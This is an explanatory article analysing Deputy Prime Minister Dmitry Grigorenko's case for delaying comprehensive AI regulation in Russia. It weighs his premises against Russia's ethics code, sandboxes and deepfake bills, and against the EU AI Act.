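# Dmitry Grigorenko's argument against premature comprehensive AI regulation in Russia

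## Grigorenko's office and the kinds of AI rules Russia had by 2025

Dmitry Grigorenko is a deputy prime minister of Russia and chief of the government staff, the cabinet's administration. Since May 2024 he has also overseen the government's digital policy, including artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2025 he said it was too early to regulate the development and use of AI. His office later steered a framework law on AI, which took effect on 1 September 2026.

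Russia had no general AI law when Grigorenko spoke. It had a national strategy, a system of legal exemptions for testing new technology, binding rules for a few uses such as medical software, and a voluntary ethics code that large companies had helped to write. The case for waiting depends partly on how much those measures achieved.

### The post and its powers

Grigorenko made his career in the tax administration. He became deputy head of the Federal Tax Service in 2013 and deputy prime minister on 21 January 2020, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Grigorenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024). In the cabinet he oversaw finance and state supervision. Dmitry Chernyshenko, whom the Internet Governance Forum lists as deputy prime minister for digital economy and innovations from 2020, handled digital policy.

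On 11 May 2024, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin sent the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, a new cabinet list that moved digital development, communications and antitrust policy to Grigorenko. The Duma approved him on 13 May, and Mishustin was to settle the exact division of powers afterwards. Chernyshenko stayed on as deputy prime minister, responsible for science and education. Mishustin's press secretary, Boris Belyakov, explained the change in a government statement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). He said the IT industry had grown fast under Chernyshenko and the platforms it had built now needed to be put to use, which suited Grigorenko's experience of digitalising public administration.

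On 9 June 2025, Grigorenko's office told journalists that the government was creating an AI Development Center inside its Analytical Center, with Grigorenko in charge. The Center selects and spreads standard AI solutions and coordinates agencies, regions and businesses. "Our task is to make those results accessible to all Russians," the office quoted him as saying about AI in the economy and public services. Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025) adds, in the reporter's words rather than Grigorenko's, that the Center's duties include regulating the security of AI technology. That regulatory task is narrow, but it went to a body under Grigorenko four months after he said in February 2025 that it was too early to regulate.

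On 6 March 2026 Mishustin signed a directive making Grigorenko head of a new government subcommittee on AI. According to the law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* (2026), the subcommittee coordinates the use of AI across ministries, develops criteria for Russian AI models, and plans data centres and state support. Its members include the ministers for digital development, the economy, industry, health and energy, and representatives of the Defence Ministry and the Federal Security Service. A presidential commission on AI, which is outside the cabinet, ranks above the subcommittee, so Grigorenko runs only the operational side of AI policy.

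### Five kinds of rules

Arguments about whether to "regulate AI" often turn on which of these people have in mind:

- A comprehensive AI law is one statute that sets binding duties for AI across most sectors. The European Union's AI Act is the model case.
- A framework law fixes definitions, principles and powers and leaves the detail to later acts. Russia's 2026 law is one; the law firm Denuo describes it as primarily an incentive to developers.
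- Targeted regulation means binding rules for one use, sector or harm. Russian websites that use recommendation algorithms, for instance, have to inform users and publish the rules by which the algorithms work, as Daneliya and Kurbanov note in *Development of AI regulations in Russia*.
- Soft regulation is Russian officials' term for light rules: few binding duties, mostly in high-risk uses, alongside voluntary codes and standards. The central bank supplied an example when it drew up an ethics code for AI in finance and sent it to financial firms in an information letter, the Bank of Russia's *Информационное письмо Банка России о Кодексе этики*.
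- Self-regulation means rules that companies write for themselves and apply without state enforcement. The AI Ethics Code of 2021 is the main Russian case, although state bodies helped to write it.

### What was in place by early 2025

The highest-ranking document is the National Strategy for AI Development until 2030, which President Vladimir Putin approved by decree in October 2019 and heavily revised in February 2024. According to *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* by Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), the revision raised the number of areas marked for legal work from 9 to 28. All three work at Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a major AI developer, so they write as insiders. One new aim was to remove unjustified legal limits on large generative models and define their developers' responsibility.

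In *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) interpret the strategy's call for a "comprehensive system" of regulation as a decentralised system of many instruments rather than a comprehensive AI law. They reason that no single federal framework law could yet cover such varied technologies, and that forcing one through would slow them down. On that reading, Grigorenko was defending an existing policy in 2025.

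On 19 August 2020 the government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics, which ranked below the strategy. It combined statutes, ethical norms and technical standards. Its legal programme aimed to remove administrative barriers, fit AI systems into civil law, ease the circulation of data, and create regulatory sandboxes. Neznamov and his co-authors judged it more than half complete by late 2024. The concept expired on 31 December 2024, less than two months before Grigorenko spoke in February. An industry association had prepared a draft successor running to 2030.

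Some binding laws also applied to AI. Developers of diagnostic software that counts as a medical product must register it with the health regulator. Data-protection law forbids basing decisions with legal consequences solely on automated processing, unless the person affected has consented in writing. If an AI system injures someone, ordinary civil liability applies, but the victim has little certainty about whom to sue. Daneliya and Kurbanov expect courts to decide case by case whether the developer, owner, user or manufacturer must pay.

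Neznamov and colleagues cite government-backed surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The decline may be evidence that light rules work, or that developers could have taken on more duties before regulation became a serious burden.

### How an experimental legal regime sets a rule aside

An experimental legal regime, Russia's version of a regulatory sandbox, grants a time-limited exemption from named legal rules so that a technology can be tested. The basic statute dates from 31 July 2020.

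1. Parliament makes the rule waivable. A companion law of July 2021 amended sector statutes for this purpose. One change lifted the usual requirements for an ethics committee and expert council where a provider tests AI-assisted health care under a regime.
2. A company or individual entrepreneur drafts a project and submits it to the authorities for approval.
3. The government issues a resolution that establishes the regime and approves its programme, with the conditions of the test. Under one such resolution Yandex may test cars with a human test driver aboard at set locations in Moscow, and cars with nobody inside at the Skolkovo innovation centre, under remote control by an operator.
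4. Within those limits the company may disregard the named provisions without liability for breaking them. Everyone else must still obey them.
5. The company insures its liability for harm and keeps a register of the intellectual property it creates, including anything made with AI.
6. If an AI system causes harm, a commission investigates. The economy ministry can then suspend the company's place in the regime on the strength of the commission's findings, under draft rules that www1.ru's *Правовые нормы для ИИ* (2024) reported.

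The best argument for pairing sandboxes with delay is that officials can learn from such tests before they write permanent law. But of the 16 regimes under way in spring 2025, Buryaga and colleagues count 13 for unmanned vehicles, including one for driverless trucks on the motorway between Moscow and Saint Petersburg. These trials can inform a law on driverless transport but offer little guidance on chatbots, hiring software or cloned voices.

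The insurance duty in step 5 applies only to companies and entrepreneurs taking part in an experimental legal regime, according to an official summary, *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology legislation, dates the bill on AI in these regimes to 15 December 2023 and its adoption to 3 July 2024. The duty became mandatory on 5 January 2025, as Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025) records. This bill is most likely the one described in www1.ru's *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* (2025), which reported on 27 February 2025 that "in December" the government had sent the Duma an initiative obliging developers to insure against harm from their technologies. If so, the article's wording is misleading, because it suggests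 a proposal from December 2024 that covered all AI developers, when the duty was already in force and limited to regime participants. A separate draft law discussed that spring would have required insurance from operators of high-risk AI systems in general, but it came from a working group and was not yet law.

### The AI Ethics Code and the AI Alliance

The AI Alliance is an association of large Russian companies that promotes AI development. RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* reports that the Alliance wrote the AI Ethics Code with the government's Analytical Center and the economy ministry. The Alliance launched the Code on 26 October 2021. Its members at the time were the technology firms Yandex and VK, the telecoms operator MTS, Sber, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund. The Alliance also runs the Code's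 secretariat, and Neznamov's article credits what appears to be the same association with the draft successor to the 2020 concept.

The Code covers only civilian AI. Under the full text in the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), signatories "must" obey data-protection law, which already binds them. They "should" keep AI systems under human supervision and check that their algorithms and data do not involve intentional discrimination. They are only "encouraged" to take several of the more demanding steps: assessing risks over a system's whole life, bringing in a neutral third party for critical applications, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI when their rights are at stake. One clause goes further than most corporate codes by placing the use of "general" AI under state control.

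To join, an organisation sends the Alliance a written application. A commission approves it, and the Alliance enters the organisation in a public register within one working day. The signatory also appoints an ethics officer, preferably at once and otherwise within two months.

The same commission monitors the Code. Under its rules, the AI Alliance's *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023), the signatories' ethics officers elect at least seven members. The commission meets at least quarterly, may request information from signatories, and prepares an annual report on how they apply the Code. Members of the public can send it complaints through the Code's website. If a signatory breaches the Code, the commission can propose its removal from the register, which is the only sanction in the rules. The commission does not examine how government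 bodies or the central bank apply the Code, even though Buryaga and colleagues counted 21 federal and regional agencies among the Code's adherents in April 2025.

The Alliance reported in June 2025 that the Code had more than 900 signatories, over 80 of them foreign (*AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition*, 2025). By April 2026, the AI Alliance's website for the Code, *AI Ethics Code*, showed 1,294.

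### Rules written by the firms that follow them

Supporters of self-regulation, such as Buryaga and colleagues, argue that lawmakers cannot write good laws for technology they do not fully understand, and that a voluntary code lets the state signal a direction without raising barriers too early. Lawmakers can later turn principles that prove useful into binding rules. The Alliance adds in its presentation of the *AI Ethics Code* that companies gain customers' trust and a channel to the state, while officials can base policy on a public consensus.

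The objection is that the companies have a strong incentive to keep the rules weak. For *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2022) interviewed 50 Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. They found that the large technology companies had strongly influenced the regime and had seen a chance to avoid oversight by removing concrete measures from the policy. They call the result a "regulatory gift". They say the government gave it deliberately, because officials believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. The gift also allowed ethics washing, in which a company advertises its principles instead of changing its conduct.

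The commission's make-up partly supports this. Its chairman is Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank and the lead author of the article on Russia's regulatory path. A Yandex director heads the working group on best practices. University researchers, lawyers and medical specialists also sit on the commission, but every voting member represents a signatory.

There is little evidence that signatories follow the Code. The totals count organisations that joined, and joining is easy. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined at a single congress on 18 September 2024. Organisations also have a reason to sign that has little to do with ethics, since the Code allows membership to count when the state hands out support. Figures on complaints upheld or signatories removed would be a much better test of compliance.

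Grigorenko does not appear to have based his case on any of this. In www1.ru's article of 27 February 2025, the reporter, not Grigorenko, mentions the Code alongside the postponement of regulation, and the words his office released in June 2025 mention neither the Code nor the Alliance. His connection to them is institutional. The Analytical Center, which helped create the Code, houses the AI Development Center that he oversees, and one of its officials sits on the Code's commission.

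## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

Grigorenko gave his reasons in full only on 24 September 2026, about three weeks after the framework law took effect. In February 2025, when the government was postponing legislation, the press quoted a single sentence from him. The dates matter because an official who explains a policy afterwards can choose reasons that fit how it turned out.

### The dated record

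Grigorenko had little reason to speak for the government on AI in 2023, because Chernyshenko still held the digital portfolio. The record effectively starts on 27 February 2025, when www1.ru quoted him as saying he did not believe the moment had come "to start with regulation" of AI development and use. The same article attributed to the government, without naming an official, the view that proposals to regulate AI should come neither too early nor too late.

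The two-year horizon has weaker support. www1.ru opened its article by saying that Russia would introduce no AI legislation for two years, but it did not attribute the figure to anyone or cite a news agency. Grigorenko's quoted sentence gives no time limit, so there is no good basis for saying that he promised a two-year delay. If someone in the government did give that figure, the plan changed. The two years would have run until February 2027, but by 6 February 2026 Grigorenko's office was describing a framework law that the government had begun to draft, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026).

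### Five premises

Grigorenko gave the fullest version of the argument in an interview with Vesti, Russian state television's news service, titled *Все технологии, так или иначе, рождаются не по правилам* (2026). He argued that new technologies appear first and rules follow. In his view, AI changes so quickly that a rule may be out of date almost as soon as the state adopts it, and it is unclear what to regulate. He also argued that early rules only slow development. He concluded that the state should wait and that its skill lies in appearing "at the right moment with the right rules".

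| Premise | 24 September 2026 | 27 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies come before rules | Grigorenko's words | Absent |
| Rules soon go out of date | Grigorenko's words | Absent |
| It is unclear what to regulate | Grigorenko's words | A remark by www1.ru that Russia needs to watch experience abroad |
| Early rules slow development | Vesti's paraphrase of him | www1.ru's own wording |
| The state should act at the right moment | Grigorenko's words | www1.ru's paraphrase of the government |

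Only the last two premises have a clear counterpart in 2025, and www1.ru did not quote Grigorenko on either. He may well have held all five at the time. But the claim that rules go out of date, on which much of the later version depends, is not documented as a reason for the decision to wait.

### Technology first, rules later

Grigorenko compared invention in computing to scientific discovery. He told Vesti that nobody gives programmers a set of rules and then asks them to invent something that complies.

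This is roughly right about chatbots, but he said it of "all technologies", and Russian practice has exceptions. A company has to register new diagnostic software as a medical product, under rules older than the software. Parliament also legislated for AI well before most Russians had used a chatbot. A 2020 federal law set up a five-year experimental legal regime for AI in Moscow, as St Petersburg University notes in a summary of its lawyers' work on AI regulation.

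Even without exceptions, the premise would only describe the past. A rule fits the pattern whether it arrives six months or twenty years after a technology, so a government cannot use the pattern to decide how long to wait. Grigorenko seems to accept this, since he added that neither extreme was suitable. The premise does rule out writing rules for a technology that does not yet exist, but his opponents in Russia were not asking for that.

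### Rules that go out of date

Grigorenko said that a regulation may no longer be relevant "the day after tomorrow," by the time the state adopts it. This is a more serious problem for some kinds of rules than for others.

The technical details in an AI law go out of date fastest. A June 2026 draft of the Russian AI law applied only to models with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Models of a given size keep getting more capable, so lawmakers would have to revisit any such threshold regularly. A liability rule lasts much longer. If the law makes whoever deploys an AI system compensate the people it injures, the rule still works when engineers replace one kind of model with another. Legal definitions fall in between, because they will go out of date if they are tied to today's methods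 but may not if they describe what a system does.

In May 2026, Elvira Nabiullina, the head of Russia's central bank, called overregulation the main risk in AI, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She still wanted the law to contain general concepts and the state to encourage domestic models. She objected to detailed restrictions imposed because of risks that she thought not everyone understood. Grigorenko's premise supports her position better than it supports having no AI statute.

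Rapid change also cannot explain why 2025 was too early and 2026 was not. If rapid change makes rules pointless, they will stay pointless for as long as the change lasts, and it has not stopped. Grigorenko told Vesti in the same September 2026 interview that the technology was very quickly changing "everything around", and his government's law was already in force by then.

### Not knowing what to regulate

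The third premise is the strongest of the five, and it is half of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology early on but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. Later the effects are plain, but firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

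Grigorenko's argument covers the first half. A government that legislates early may guard against the wrong things, and a bad statute can be as hard to remove as a bad technology. But in his answer to Vesti he did not address the second half, the difficulty of regulating later, which was already growing. In July 2026 Vesti reported him as saying that the government staff, which he heads, was introducing 40 AI-based services. As officials come to rely on each service, a later rule against that kind of use becomes more awkward for the state itself.

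Waiting another year is justified if the improvement in the eventual rule outweighs the harm done in that year plus the added difficulty of changing habits and systems that have settled in the meantime. This balance will differ from one use of AI to another. A year's experience might greatly improve a general statute on large models, but lawmakers would learn little by waiting to address a harm that people already understand.

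Some harms were in that second group by February 2025. United Russia, the ruling party, had been working since 2023 on a bill against fraud committed with AI, according to the article that carried Grigorenko's statement. Yandex, which had an obvious interest in light rules, told www1.ru that it was important to respond to real risks rather than phobias. That is an argument for choosing the targets of regulation carefully, which is possible only if somebody can identify them.

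Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. On that view, the government had more choices than legislating or waiting. It could pass a narrow rule with an expiry date, or require companies to report incidents so that officials would know more when they wrote the permanent law. Experimental legal regimes fit the advice well, although most of those under way in 2025 concerned unmanned vehicles.

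### Whether early rules slow development

The claim that early rules hold technology back predates Grigorenko's statement. On 12 December 2024 Alexander Vedyakhin, the deputy head of Sberbank, told Reuters that taking away the right to experiment would halt development. He warned that once bans appeared, "we may start losing the race in artificial intelligence" (Brussels Signal, *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says*, 2024). Sberbank's view is informed, because it develops AI, but not neutral, because it would have had to comply with any new rules.

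Vedyakhin was talking about bans, and the claim is plausible for them. It is much less clear for definitions, or for a rule that settles who pays for an accident. Such a rule can speed up adoption, because a hospital or factory may hesitate to buy a system when nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes. Grigorenko made a similar point in another interview, on 8 July 2026. In Vesti's paraphrase, he considered further development of AI impossible at this stage without legal regulation. That is compatible with his argument for waiting only if the timing or the content of the rules makes the difference, and he has not said which.

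Regulation was also only one of several things slowing Russian AI. *AI Regulation in Russia*, by the consultancy Kesarev, lists sanctions and export restrictions since February 2022, a sharp drop in venture investment, the restructuring of large technology companies and the emigration of skilled people. In the surveys that Neznamov and his co-authors cite, most AI developers did not see regulation as a major obstacle, though a badly designed law could have changed that. Postponing a law would not bring back engineers who have emigrated or let companies import restricted chips. Grigorenko's main evidence for the premise is Europe, where he says strict rules slowed the technology.

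### The right moment

The government warned in 2025 against regulating AI too early or too late, but it did not say how to recognise the right time. Without a way to do that, the advice is not useful, because everyone agrees that the state should act at the right time.

Grigorenko came closest to giving a test for when to regulate at the Global Digital Forum on 8 October 2026. *Григоренко: Необходимо создать международное регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, paraphrases him as saying that the question of rules arises after a technology has come into mass use. By his account, AI now meets that condition. In September he had said that more than half of Russians use domestic AI models, Vesti reported. He also told Vesti that people had either got used to AI or resigned themselves to it, and that it was only a matter of time before everyone used it, as with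 the internet.

Mass use is a poor trigger on its own. Grigorenko named no threshold, so nobody can check whether AI fell short of it in February 2025 and had passed it a year later. Collingridge also argues that change becomes expensive once a technology is in mass use, so a government that waits until then accepts the worse side of his dilemma in return for better information. That trade may be reasonable for a writing assistant, but it is harder to defend for software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job, because the people affected often cannot tell that a mistake came from a system.

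In July 2026, Grigorenko gave a different reason for the law, based on industrial policy. He told Vesti that countries were now competing over whose models were better, and that supporting Russian developers required legal concepts and criteria for identifying them. Those needs do not depend on how many people use AI or how many it has harmed, and a ministry distributing support in 2025 would have found the same criteria useful.

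A government could state in advance its test for when to legislate, so that outsiders could tell whether it was waiting for something specific or simply delaying. It might promise to legislate once courts had faced a certain number of injury cases in which they could not tell who was liable, or once the results of an experimental regime had been reported.

### The case for legislating sooner

Alexander Khinshtein, who then chaired the Duma's Information Policy Committee, made the opposing case on 11 April 2024, ten months before Grigorenko's statement. He welcomed the ethical declarations that businesses had accepted but thought them insufficient. He said AI appeared in only two Russian laws, and only in provisions that refer to other rules. Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) quotes him asking why a country that regulates the internet should not regulate AI, "at least by giving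 it a certain legal framework". He expected a planned Digital Code to cover AI, but work on the text had not started.

Khinshtein shared Grigorenko's main worry. He said that a law must not "arrest technical progress", and he described something closer to a framework law than to a comprehensive AI law on the European model. The two men disagreed mainly about whether parliament could yet write a law that did no damage. Khinshtein argued for a law on the grounds that AI was spreading into more areas of life and that humans must stay in control. But he did not name a harm that existing law failed to cover, so it is hard to say what a law passed in 2024 would have achieved.

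Lawyers at St Petersburg University were more specific in an undated report on industrial AI, which recommends special regulation at federal level. Vladislav Arkhipov, who heads the legal group, singles out the limits on using datasets for machine learning as a question that needs new rules. In other areas, such as copyright protection, he often considers the existing position justified. He also wants the law to be technologically neutral, so that duties are not tied to a particular technical method, and he accepts that lawmakers will have to keep reviewing what neutrality requires. This is a fairly good answer to the worry about rules going out of date, but it is less convincing for consumer chatbots, since the report dealt with factories, farms and smart homes.

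Academic opinion was divided. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, argues in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом*, written after the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, that it is premature to fix principles for AI in legislation. Russia's national strategy already lists 11 principles, including safety, transparency and technological sovereignty, but they are only recommendations, and neither the courts nor the responsible agencies have worked out in any depth what they mean. Turning them into statute at that point would give legal force to terms whose meaning is unsettled.

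Her article supports Grigorenko more on timing than on substance. Kharitonova does not trust developers to apply ethical principles unaided. She notes that they are under constant pressure to cut costs and raise profits, and that many follow the letter of a code rather than its spirit. She instead proposes writing technical standards for AI software, which the state could later enforce by certifying products and penalising companies that breach the standards. This would provide more enforcement than the voluntary AI Ethics Code, and it could start before any general law.

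### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Deepfake fraud is a good test of the argument because the harm is easy to describe. A deepfake is a realistic AI imitation of a real person's voice or face. A criminal copies the voice of someone's daughter, rings the parent and asks for money. Taking the money is already fraud under Russian law, however the criminal produced the voice, so prosecuting the caller doesn't require a comprehensive AI law.

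A targeted rule can raise the sentence when a criminal uses a deepfake, or extend liability to people who helped. At a legal forum in St Petersburg in June 2026, the Justice Ministry official Vladimir Vedernikov called for liability for everyone who shared the intent, from the person who made the fake to those who took the profits. SecurityLab's *Голос вашей мамы в трубке может быть дипфейком* (2026) objects that in practice investigators can find the person who rang the victim or received the money far more easily than the others.

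Rules can also target the phone call or the bank transfer rather than the AI. Rossiyskaya Gazeta carried an announcement that from 15 October 2026 telephone operators would block calls from banks without call-labelling contracts. This kind of measure makes it harder to pose as a bank, but it doesn't stop a scammer from imitating someone's daughter. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, counted 19 laws against fraud in general since 2021 in a statement that the State Duma published on 28 August 2026. Parliament was therefore able to act on fraud while the government was postponing a general AI law.

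Bills aimed at AI itself met more resistance. In spring 2025, Duma deputies proposed amending Article 63 of the Criminal Code to make the use of AI in a crime an aggravating circumstance. The government's draft reply called this premature, according to www1.ru's *AI is not yet an aggravating factor* (2025), which relied on the news outlet Baza. The draft, which agencies were still reviewing, argued that AI needed a systematic approach and that isolated amendments could create legal uncertainty.

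That reply is hard to reconcile with the February statement. According to the February statement, it was too early to start regulating AI development and use, but according to the May reply, a narrow amendment had to wait for a systematic approach. A government that holds both positions rejects a general law as premature and rejects a targeted rule because there is no general law. Neither document shows that Grigorenko took the second position, but he was chief of the government's staff when it drafted the reply.

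The same obstacle came up again a year later. On 14 July 2026, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026) reported a new bill from deputies of the LDPR party and two senators. It covered AI-made recordings and images of things a person never said or did, or of an invented person. This wording describes the deception more than the technology, so it should remain applicable fairly well as the technology changes. The government objected that no sectoral law yet governed deepfakes, and that putting the term into criminal law alone carried "significant risks" of incorrect enforcement, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026) reported. Yet only weeks earlier, the drafters of the government's AI law had dropped its labelling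 rules and postponed those on liability, either of which might have been a start on such sectoral rules.

Russia's Supreme Court raised a better objection, that few criminal cases so far had involved AI. It therefore preferred to write deepfakes into particular offences, such as fraud, instead of the general list of aggravating circumstances. A circumstance on that list can affect the sentence for almost any crime, whereas a change to the fraud article would cover only the conduct that worries people. The Court's suggestion is targeted regulation in the strict sense and does not require a comprehensive law.

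That summer the Investigative Committee, Russia's main federal investigating agency, also prepared its own bill on crimes committed with AI and other digital technology. The deputy Alexander Tolmachev stressed in Life.ru's *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026) that the penalty would not be for using AI as such. On 12 August Vedomosti's *В Госдуму внесли проект об ужесточении наказания за дипфейки* (2026) reported that a bill on tougher criminal liability for offences involving AI and deepfakes had reached the Duma, more than three years after United Russia began work on the subject.

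That delay has probably done less harm than headlines about cloned voices suggest, at least in sentencing. Ordinary fraud law applied throughout, and a longer sentence deters little if the police cannot find the person who made the fake. The small number of court cases is weak evidence that the problem is small, though, because a victim may never learn that the voice was artificial and an investigator may not need to prove it. The delay does more harm to prevention, since victims are left to detect fakes themselves until banks, phone operators and voice-cloning services have workable duties.

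## The EU AI Act as his counterexample, and his call for international rules

In an interview on 24 September 2026, Grigorenko called European regulation strict and said that because of it "we do not see" technological development of AI in Europe today. He added that Europeans were now discussing deregulating what they had adopted a few years ago. Vesti's summary described Europe as discussing the repeal of its rules, which is stronger than the words it quoted. Grigorenko did not name a law, but he almost certainly meant the AI Act.

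### How the AI Act works

Most governments had responded to AI with guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead, as Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, points out. How much the Act demands depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases.
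- High risk: companies may sell and use these systems if they meet a long list of duties. Examples are exam scoring, credit scoring, CV sorting and the safety components of surgical robots.
- Limited risk: the duties concern transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal risk: most AI systems, for which the Act adds no particular duties.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, regardless of how people later use them. Their developers must write technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model. The Act's annexes detail both duties (EU-OSHA, 2024). Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

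Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties and for developers of general-purpose models. For small firms, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

The duties take effect in stages, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates. The current timetable is in the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

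| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, without duties on companies |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent and of children; marking of synthetic content by older systems |
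| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

### One job application under both sets of rules

In the EU, ranking job applicants by their CVs with software counts as a high-risk use. The software's developer will have to manage risks over the product's whole life, run a quality management system, write documentation that lets authorities check compliance, and train the software on data that meet set quality criteria. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the developer process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where it cannot find and correct bias in any other way. The developer assesses its own compliance and registers the product. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric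 systems can require an outside inspector's approval.

The employer must also put a competent person in charge of overseeing the system and tell applicants that it is using the system. A public employer must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. An applicant who is turned down can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, under the article reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024).

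Almost none of this helps an applicant in Paris today. The duties on hiring software start in December 2027, and they don't cover software already on sale by then until its developer significantly changes the design. The right to an explanation has not been postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which has, so an applicant probably cannot use it yet. For now, the applicant can rely on data-protection law, ordinary discrimination law and the ban on emotion recognition.

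In Moscow the applicant relies on general law. The Labour Code forbids unjustified refusals to hire. A rejected applicant can demand the reason in writing, which the employer must supply within seven working days, and can then sue. The data-protection rule against fully automated decisions also applies, unless a recruiter takes the final decision, even by merely approving the software's ranking. If the applicant consented in writing to a fully automated decision, the employer must explain how it works and answer an objection within 30 days.

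The main difference is that Russian law does not oblige the developer to look for bias before anyone applies, or to keep the records that would reveal it. An applicant can contest a single refusal but would find it very hard to show that the software gives lower scores to women over 50, for example.

Grigorenko accepts that people need protection of this kind. In the same September interview, he said that regulation is also necessary because citizens should see guarantees from the state that AI is safe, know the rules for using it, be able to appeal, and know where to turn when something does not work. In hiring, Russian law already provides a way to appeal but no guarantee of safety. Duties on developers like the European ones would be one way to provide that guarantee.

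### Whether the rules caused Europe's lag

Taken literally, the claim that Europe has no AI development is wrong. The European Parliament's briefing lists the French company Mistral's models alongside OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg develops image generators, and DeepL in Cologne develops translation models. Grigorenko presumably meant that no European company rivals the American and Chinese leaders, which is a fair description.

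The dates do not support Grigorenko's explanation of the lag. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, described it in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, before any company had duties under the Act. He noted that American developers had built about 70% of foundation models since 2017. The first bans took effect five months after the report and covered practices such as social scoring, which have little to do with training a language model. Duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the high-risk duties, the most burdensome part of the Act, have not yet begun.

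Companies and investors do react to laws they expect, but the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, so fear of that chapter cannot explain why Europeans had fallen behind before then. Mistral's founders started the company in April 2023, during those negotiations.

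There is better evidence that the Act is costly. Mistral lobbied against strict rules for foundation models in 2023, and in July 2025 its chief executive joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in asking for a two-year pause. These companies had an interest in lighter rules, but they also knew their own costs. Their objections make it plausible that the Act slowed some European firms, but do not show that it was the reason they were behind.

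Grigorenko could also have meant older laws, since he said that "everything" in Europe was strictly regulated. EU data-protection law has applied since 2018, and Italy's regulator used it to keep ChatGPT offline for most of April 2023. This reading fits the dates much better, but it makes a weaker argument against a comprehensive AI law, because the damage would come from data rules, which Russia also has.

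Differences in investment, computing power and electricity prices are at least as good explanations. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Training a leading model takes huge clusters of specialised chips, most of which American companies own. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. He also blamed regulation, but as one of several causes, whereas Grigorenko blames regulation alone.

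The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no comprehensive AI law but is also far behind the United States. This comparison is a fairly good test of the AI Act's effect, but not of European regulation in general, because the UK kept data-protection rules much like the EU's. Russia has also lagged without a comprehensive AI law, but its case is less informative because sanctions held its developers back over the same years.

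### Whether Europe is deregulating

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Lawmakers separated the part on AI and sped up its passage so that it would take effect before the high-risk duties began. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Parliament endorsed it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July.

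Europe had therefore already finished discussing this round of changes to the AI Act when Grigorenko spoke in September. The rest of the package, including amendments to data-protection law, was still under negotiation that summer, so his use of the present tense fits that part.

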